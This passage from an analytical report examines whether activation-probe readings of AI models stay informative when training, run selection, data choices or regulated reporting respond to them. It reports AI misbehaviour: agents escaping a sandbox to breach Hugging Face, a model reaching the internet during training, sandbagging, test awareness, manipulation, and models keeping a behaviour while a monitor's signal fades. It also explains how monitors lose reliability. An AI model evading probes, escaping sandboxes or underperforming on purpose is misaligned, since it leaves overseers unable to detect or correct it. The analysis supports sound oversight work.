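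Better evidence against that possibility comes from outside the probes. The share of claims that Gemini judged to be fixed was still rising when training stopped at step 360. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vague. When probe scores were used to select among the untrained model's candidates, success rates rose as the number of candidates grew to 256, without the reversal seen in the broken-probe example. However, Gemini had also supplied the probes' labels, so any error it makes consistently would appear in both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers checked some of its judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

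Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier in their setting than evading the probe, and that further optimisation could plausibly change this. Models trained against an internal monitor can keep a behaviour while the monitor's signal fades. So a developer who trained a model to lower its hazard reading could not treat the lower reading as evidence of lower hazard.

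### Training a model to represent the state

Developers may also train on the probed variable because doing so makes the model better at its task. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues did this in a 2025 workshop paper, *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, using a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, which has 24 coloured squares and about 3.67 million possible states. Their eight-layer transformers read a scrambled cube and learned to write the shortest list of moves that solves it.

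Some of the models first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves. For each square i, a matrix Wᵢ turned the final activations h into a prediction, and training minimised

L = Σᵢ CrossEntropy(Wᵢ h, Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the square's true colour. This is also the loss for fitting 24 linear probes, but here training changed the network's own weights as well as W, which made its activations easier for a linear probe to read. Other models learned to predict colours and moves at the same time.

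New linear probes then decoded the cube's state more accurately from both kinds of model than from models trained on moves alone. That by itself is unsurprising, because state-prediction training rewards a decodable state. Othello-GPT's training did not reward a decodable board, so a high probe score was evidence that the network had learned to represent the board because doing so helped it predict moves. After state-prediction training, a high score mainly shows that the training worked, not that the network uses the state to choose its moves.

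Gupta and colleagues tested whether the models used their representation of the cube by replacing it with that of a different cube that was equally far from being solved but shared no good next move with the original. The models trained on the state more often chose a good move for the substituted cube. They also solved more cubes after reinforcement learning, with the largest gains on the harder ones. Training on the state raised both the probe's score and the models' ability, so the score still gave some information about ability.

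The evidence is narrow. The study, which the researchers call work in progress, tested one small architecture on one puzzle, with five random seeds per method. The models that learned state prediction first also had an extra training stage, though the models that learned both tasks at once improved without one.

Training on the state directly makes an early-warning system harder to calibrate. Suppose a developer has learned from ordinary runs that a probe score of 0.9 tends to come shortly before a capability. A run that includes such training might reach 0.9 much earlier, when the model can do very little with that information. Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake, because the cube results suggest that such a model could gain more from later reinforcement learning. The developer would need new calibration runs for the new recipe, and would have to know that the recipe includes this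 kind of training. A team that adds it to improve performance may not think to tell the people who run the probes.

### Choosing data by the score

Adjusting the training data in response to a probe is a gentler way to apply the same pressure. Liu and colleagues, whose probes predict benchmark results, suggest that developers could use such predictions during a run to adjust the data mixture or other settings. Their purpose is benign. If a model is falling behind in mathematics, for example, developers could give it more mathematics data. Goodfire's *Large Language Models*, a page about the company's products and research, describes using probes after pretraining to trace a harmful behaviour to particular training examples. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, and leaving out problematic data sources reduced it by 84%.

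Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the risk with a teacher whose pupils take two exams. The exams measure related abilities, so their scores are correlated. If the teacher trains general test-taking skill, both scores rise, but the remaining differences between pupils depend more on the peculiarities of each exam, and the scores become less correlated. Training data similarly affects both what a probe can decode and what the model can do. After many adjustments to the data, the probe's score may be a weaker indicator of ability than it was in the runs used to validate it.

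Repeated adjustment can also accumulate error. Random noise changes with each reading, but a permanent flaw in the probe, such as scoring a certain style of text too highly, can push the data a little further in the same direction with every decision. The reductions that Goodfire reports are in the model's behaviour, which is much stronger evidence than a lower score from the probe that chose the examples would have been.

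### Keeping the monitor separate

Keeping some probes out of both training and selection helps, but the protection is incomplete if their errors are correlated with those of the probes in use. Probes that read the same activations and learned from the same labels will usually share some errors. In the example of the 16 runs, suppose the developer has a second probe with the same amount of noise and looks at it only after choosing a run. If its errors are independent of the first probe's, its reading of the chosen run is correct on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reading has half the bias of the first and is on average 0.62σ too low.

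OpenAI applies a similar separation to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. During reinforcement learning, automated graders (usually other language models) read transcripts and give scores that affect the reward. If a grader reads the reasoning, training can reward reasoning that looks good, and a monitor that relies on it becomes less informative. OpenAI therefore tries to hide the reasoning from graders. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares written reasoning to the activations that probes read, since both may contain information that training rewards the model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

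Such a rule can be broken by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's conduct, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis. Probes are easier to keep separate from the reward in one respect. A grader that receives a whole transcript sees the reasoning unless someone removes it, but activations enter the reward only if someone builds a probe into it.

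Even if graders never see a probe's signal, staff may still act on it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first layer of monitoring on all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Other models then review the reasoning and actions, and serious cases go to a human. If staff respond to an alarm by changing the training environment or stopping the run, they are selecting by the probe's score, even though it never enters the reward. A probe that never influences a decision would be useless, but the developer can record each decision that used a probe and stop treating that probe as an independent check on the outcome.

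OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also evaluates monitorability during training and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully. This is reassuring about ordinary training, but the finding concerns written reasoning and provides little evidence about probes that developers select on.

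Outside assessors could hold the withheld probes if they don't also help debug the model. Under agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. METR, an independent evaluator, will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Probes used for debugging guide changes to the model, so someone else would need to keep a different set for the final check.

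### More probes, fresh labels and behaviour

Using several probes also reduces the selection effect. If the developer in the example averages four probes with independent errors and picks the run with the lowest average, that run is 0.39σ more capable than its reading, down from 1.25σ with one probe. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is 0.87σ, and it would still be 0.72σ with an unlimited number of such probes. Probes for different variables, with labels from different sources and training examples built by different teams, would probably share fewer errors than four probes refitted on the same data.

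Refitting a probe on fresh labels helps when training has moved or reshaped a representation. This is more reliable for world-model variables than for deception, because a simulator's labels don't depend on the model's conduct. Deception labels are based on that conduct, so if a model has learned to look honest, the labels would be wrong before the probe was. Refitting also doesn't undo selection. If the developer chose a run whose representation happens to be hard for linear probes to read, a new linear probe will give the same low reading.

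Behavioural tests can check a probe without relying on activations. If the probe gives a low hazard reading, the model should fail the task even after serious attempts to elicit the capability. If the model succeeds, developers have good reason to distrust the probe. They must also keep the tests out of the selection, or the results will have the same bias. Before the capability appears, though, the model will fail the tests whether or not the probe works, so developers can't check a reading this way when early warning would be most valuable.

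When OpenAI replayed the activity of the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. However, the replay used the behavior of earlier models, whose training could not have responded to the new monitors. A live case from September is stronger evidence because the system flagged, within 15 minutes, a model that had reached the internet during training. In both cases, the complete system, including its reviewer models, detected actions that had already begun. To find out whether the probes remain informative, OpenAI would have to score them separately on later models, including ones it chose or changed because of earlier alarms.

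## Would probe readings stay informative once they are reported and regulated?

A probe's readings can mislead even if no one trains against the probe or uses it to pick a run, because whoever reports a reading decides how to measure it, what to compare it with and whether to publish it. Developers already make these decisions about other safety measurements, which gives some idea of how they would report probe readings.

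### Snapshots of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its published report on testing that frontier model, compares in detail the internals of an early snapshot from post-training (the stages after pretraining) with those of the final model. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. It then ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation rose between the early snapshot and the final model.

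On texts designed to tempt the model into misconduct, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. For one set, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's remarks about being tested. Activations on ordinary pretraining documents, the control, barely changed.

A second comparison used the model's outputs. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score z, called a logit. Anthropic exaggerated the effect of training by sampling from

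z_amplified = z_final + α (z_final − z_earlier)

where the earlier scores came from a previous snapshot or from the older Claude Sonnet 4. If a word's score rose from 1 to 2 during training, it becomes 3 at α = 1. With the differences amplified, the model remarked more often that it was being tested, and often did so sooner.

Anthropic also tested whether these representations affect behaviour. In 100 tempting scenarios, the unaltered model never misbehaved and said in over 80% of cases that it suspected a test. Suppressing some of the directions linked to this suspicion raised the misconduct rate to at most 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features produced no misconduct. However, in 1,000 responses from the early snapshot, the features distinguished good conduct from bad only slightly better than chance when the model had not mentioned a test.

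Whether a situation is a test is a fact about the model's surroundings, so it is close to a world-model variable. But Anthropic took readings at only two snapshots, both after pretraining, which is too few to show when a rise began. It used the readings to interpret the model's good behaviour, not to forecast a skill.

Anthropic sampled transcripts throughout the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview, which it introduced in April as its most capable model to date (Anthropic, 2026). hugobowne's *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card, lists deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) and awareness of being tested among the concepts the company tracked. According to hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, an automated system flagged transcripts where a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, and this turned up episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security.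 The method is good for finding transcripts that someone should read, but it doesn't necessarily show a trend. If the percentile is recalculated for each sample, about the same share will exceed it however much the model has changed.

Anthropic has compared snapshots on dangerous capabilities by looking at behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, it had another model check 1,000 transcripts of capability tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Some of the transcripts came from two half-trained snapshots, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. OpenAI's activation probes, described in the last section, do take internal readings, but they look for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning and were not capability indicators.

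### One model, several readings

Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their own Pythia sweeps because it used whichever layer had scored best on the test data. A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.60 at each of 32 layers, and a researcher measures it on 400 trials. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.0245

If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the 32 scores will on average be 0.65, which is 2.07 standard errors too high, and the lowest will be 0.55. A company that wants to advertise its model's grasp of computer networks could report the highest score, and one that wants to stay below a safety limit could report the lowest. Because all the layers process the same prompts, their errors will be partly correlated, and chance alone will produce a smaller gap. But layers also differ in what a probe can read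 from them, which can make the gap much larger.

The layer is only one of the choices. The examples below come from studies described in earlier sections.

| Choice | How it affected a published result |
|---|---|
| Layer | In Pythia-1.4B, the best layer ended 0.317 above the final layer |
| Prompts | In untrained OLMo 3, a harmfulness probe scored near chance or near its maximum, depending on the benign prompts |
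| Probe type | After reinforcement learning, a frozen probe scored 0.714 and a refitted one 0.792 |
| Baseline | The final-layer accuracy in Pythia-1.4B is 2.3 times one baseline and 9.6 times another |
| Threshold | Howe's original event criterion became useless in one run because of a single outlier |
| Checkpoints | Accuracy rose over 14 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B but showed no trend over 6 early checkpoints of the 7B model |

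A researcher could defend most of these choices, but a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which were made before the results and which after. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge this problem in their own work. They have the summary results for OLMo-2 but not the program that produced them, so nobody can check how the layer was chosen, and they treat those results as only descriptive.

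Behavioural tests leave similar room for choice. In Qin and colleagues' tests of software repair, changing only the log format raised one model's success rate from about 4% to 33%. Readers know how much the format mattered because the researchers published both figures. A developer running a probe on its own unreleased checkpoints might show outsiders only the figure it preferred.

### An estimate of 1.88 against a limit of 2

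A recent dispute over a different indicator shows how these choices matter when something depends on the result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds that bring further safety obligations, including one concerning whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research and development. To estimate the pace, Anthropic combines many benchmark results into an index and divides its recent rate of growth by its earlier rate. As could happen with a regulated probe, the developer calculates its own noisy score and compares it with a fixed limit.

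METR, an outside evaluator, examined this claim with access to internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its answer depended heavily on which models it counted and how it analysed them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The last row below comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

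| Estimate by | Models or method | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its card for Haiku 5.5 | Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7× |
| METR | Including unreleased models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR | Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR | Range over alternative analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Anthropic, in its card for Mythos 5.2 | Its latest estimate | 1.88× (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

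In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic concluded that use of the model did not double the pace of its research. Mowshowitz objects that 32 of the company's 100 refits of the trend gave a factor of 2 or more, so the company could not be confident that the true factor was below the limit. Anthropic's position has some support, because the index measures acceleration from any cause, while the threshold concerns only acceleration due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.88 comes from AI, the relevant factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 1.70. But METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument by deciding in advance what to measure and how confident it had to be.

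The August version of the dispute is more troubling. Anthropic stated in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group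 says*.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the private central estimate, but it left readers more confident than the private document justified. A developer could do the same by reporting that a probe's score was below the alarm level without saying how close it was.

### Incentives in both directions

A high probe reading for a dangerous capability may require a developer to add safeguards, delay a release or answer to a regulator. The same capability can also be a selling point. Anthropic promoted Mythos 5.2 partly on its skill at finding security flaws. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A probe for that skill would interest both a buyer who wants to fix those flaws and a regulator worried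 about attacks.

Investors are another audience. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and began presenting its planned share offering to investors the next day. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also updated its filing for the offering on 10 November, disclosing that it had determined the research threshold was met. This doesn't formally contradict the system card, because the policy applies when the company observes *or expects* the acceleration, and the filing relied on what the company expected from future models. But someone who read only the card would have had a different impression. Because some pressures push published readings up and others push them down, a regulator can't correct for them by assuming that every reading is too low.

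Developers also have reasons to withhold the details that would make a reading verifiable. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would worsen the risks.

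The second argument could well apply to probes. If a company discovers that a representation forms shortly before a valuable skill, its competitors could train for that representation, much as Gupta and colleagues trained networks to represent a Rubik's Cube. But the same argument also serves the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't judge whether publishing the redacted evidence would be dangerous without seeing it.

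Some assessments are published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might operate outside their developers' control. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But evidence about rogue agents probably reveals less about how to build a better model than evidence about what drives progress does. Probe readings that predict capabilities seem closer to the second kind, so companies would probably redact them more heavily.

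Disclosure is still worthwhile, even when it is voluntary and incomplete. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong and that the company revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information it did not have to disclose. Critics can also check published claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November, METR could not show the public most of its best evidence, but people outside the company now have an independent estimate that puts the acceleration at about double, with wide uncertainty.

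### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to produce documents and report incidents. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Those summaries could include probe readings from an unreleased model, but the law doesn't require developers to take any, and a rising probe score isn't by itself a reportable incident.

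SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a company chose to report probe readings from a layer that made its model look good, the choice would be hard to challenge under that standard, since researchers often have defensible reasons to prefer one layer. The redaction rules may be more useful. A company can remove trade secrets from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. Investigators could later compare the two versions, but too late for an early warning.

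New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to evaluate their most capable models with state-of-the-art methods and report the results to the EU's AI Office. The code's examples of these methods include question sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people. A developer could include a probe in its evaluation but does not have to.

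Writing a probe score into law would be premature because no one can calibrate one well. A legal limit would also give developers a strong incentive to measure in ways that keep the score under it. Requiring them to keep checkpoints and record how they took each reading would be more sensible, because this would be useful even if the first probes turned out to be bad indicators.

### What the remedies would need from developers

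The simplest protection is to fix the protocol before training begins. The developer would write down the layer, token position, prompts, probe type, baseline, threshold and schedule of checkpoints, and deposit the document with someone who can vouch for its date. To keep the contents confidential, the developer could deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone edits it. The developer would also have to log any later changes to the protocol, which are likely in a run that lasts months.

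Howe's work on small transformers shows that advance registration is feasible, but a registered protocol can still be a bad one. When Ravulapalli and Chadha probed for values computed by a program, three of four models met the preregistered criterion, although none clearly beat the stricter baseline. A developer with the same protocol could have announced a success without breaking its own rules. Ravulapalli and Chadha's registered test on CRUXEval-O had the opposite problem, since it counted as a failure even though there were too few errors to show much either way. Someone outside the company should review the protocol before the run, and the protocol should allow for an inconclusive result.

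Undisclosed test prompts would stop a developer from tuning its probe to the test. An outside body could prepare 4,000 labelled prompts, give the developer a random half and keep the other half hidden. If the probe is about 70% accurate, each half would measure its accuracy to within about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the difference between the two results would be accurate to within about 3 points. A gap of 5 points would therefore suggest that the developer had tuned the probe to the prompts it could see. The developer would have to run the hidden half on systems that keep no copy of the prompts, or let the outside body run it.

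Hidden prompts can still look artificial, and recent models readily detect this. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, flagged possible tests in their output more often than any other recent Claude model. The features that rose during Sonnet 4.5's training also suggest that test-like prompts produce different activations from ordinary work. Some of the prompts should therefore come from real use, which would require developers to remove personal information from suitable records and share them.

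Outside evaluators could go further and choose the probes themselves. METR's recent assessment gives an idea of the effort involved. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. Evaluators checking probe readings would also need to run their own code on saved checkpoints, or at least receive activations for their own prompts. The compute would cost little, but the company would have to trust outsiders with some of its most valuable information.

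Timing is a harder problem. On 5 November, METR published its view that the models of 15 July might have crossed the early-warning threshold. That was 113 days later, longer than the 100-day training run used earlier as an example. Evaluators who work inside the company throughout a run could report much sooner. Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to match this. In the statement ETV Bharat published, McCandlish says the METR assessment is separate from that commitment but is a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful. For probes, the commitment's value will depend on whether the evaluators can see activations and raise an alarm without the company's approval.

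Publishing failed indicators would take little effort but would be embarrassing. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless probes, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to predict a capability by luck. If the probes are independent, the chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A developer that published only that one could sincerely believe it had found an early warning. To guard against this, it would have to list every probe it tried during a run, including those that gave false alarms or missed a capability that later appeared.

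Companies have little commercial reason to volunteer such a list, but other obligations can lead them to disclose failures. In a passage of its share filing that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic warned investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had occurred.
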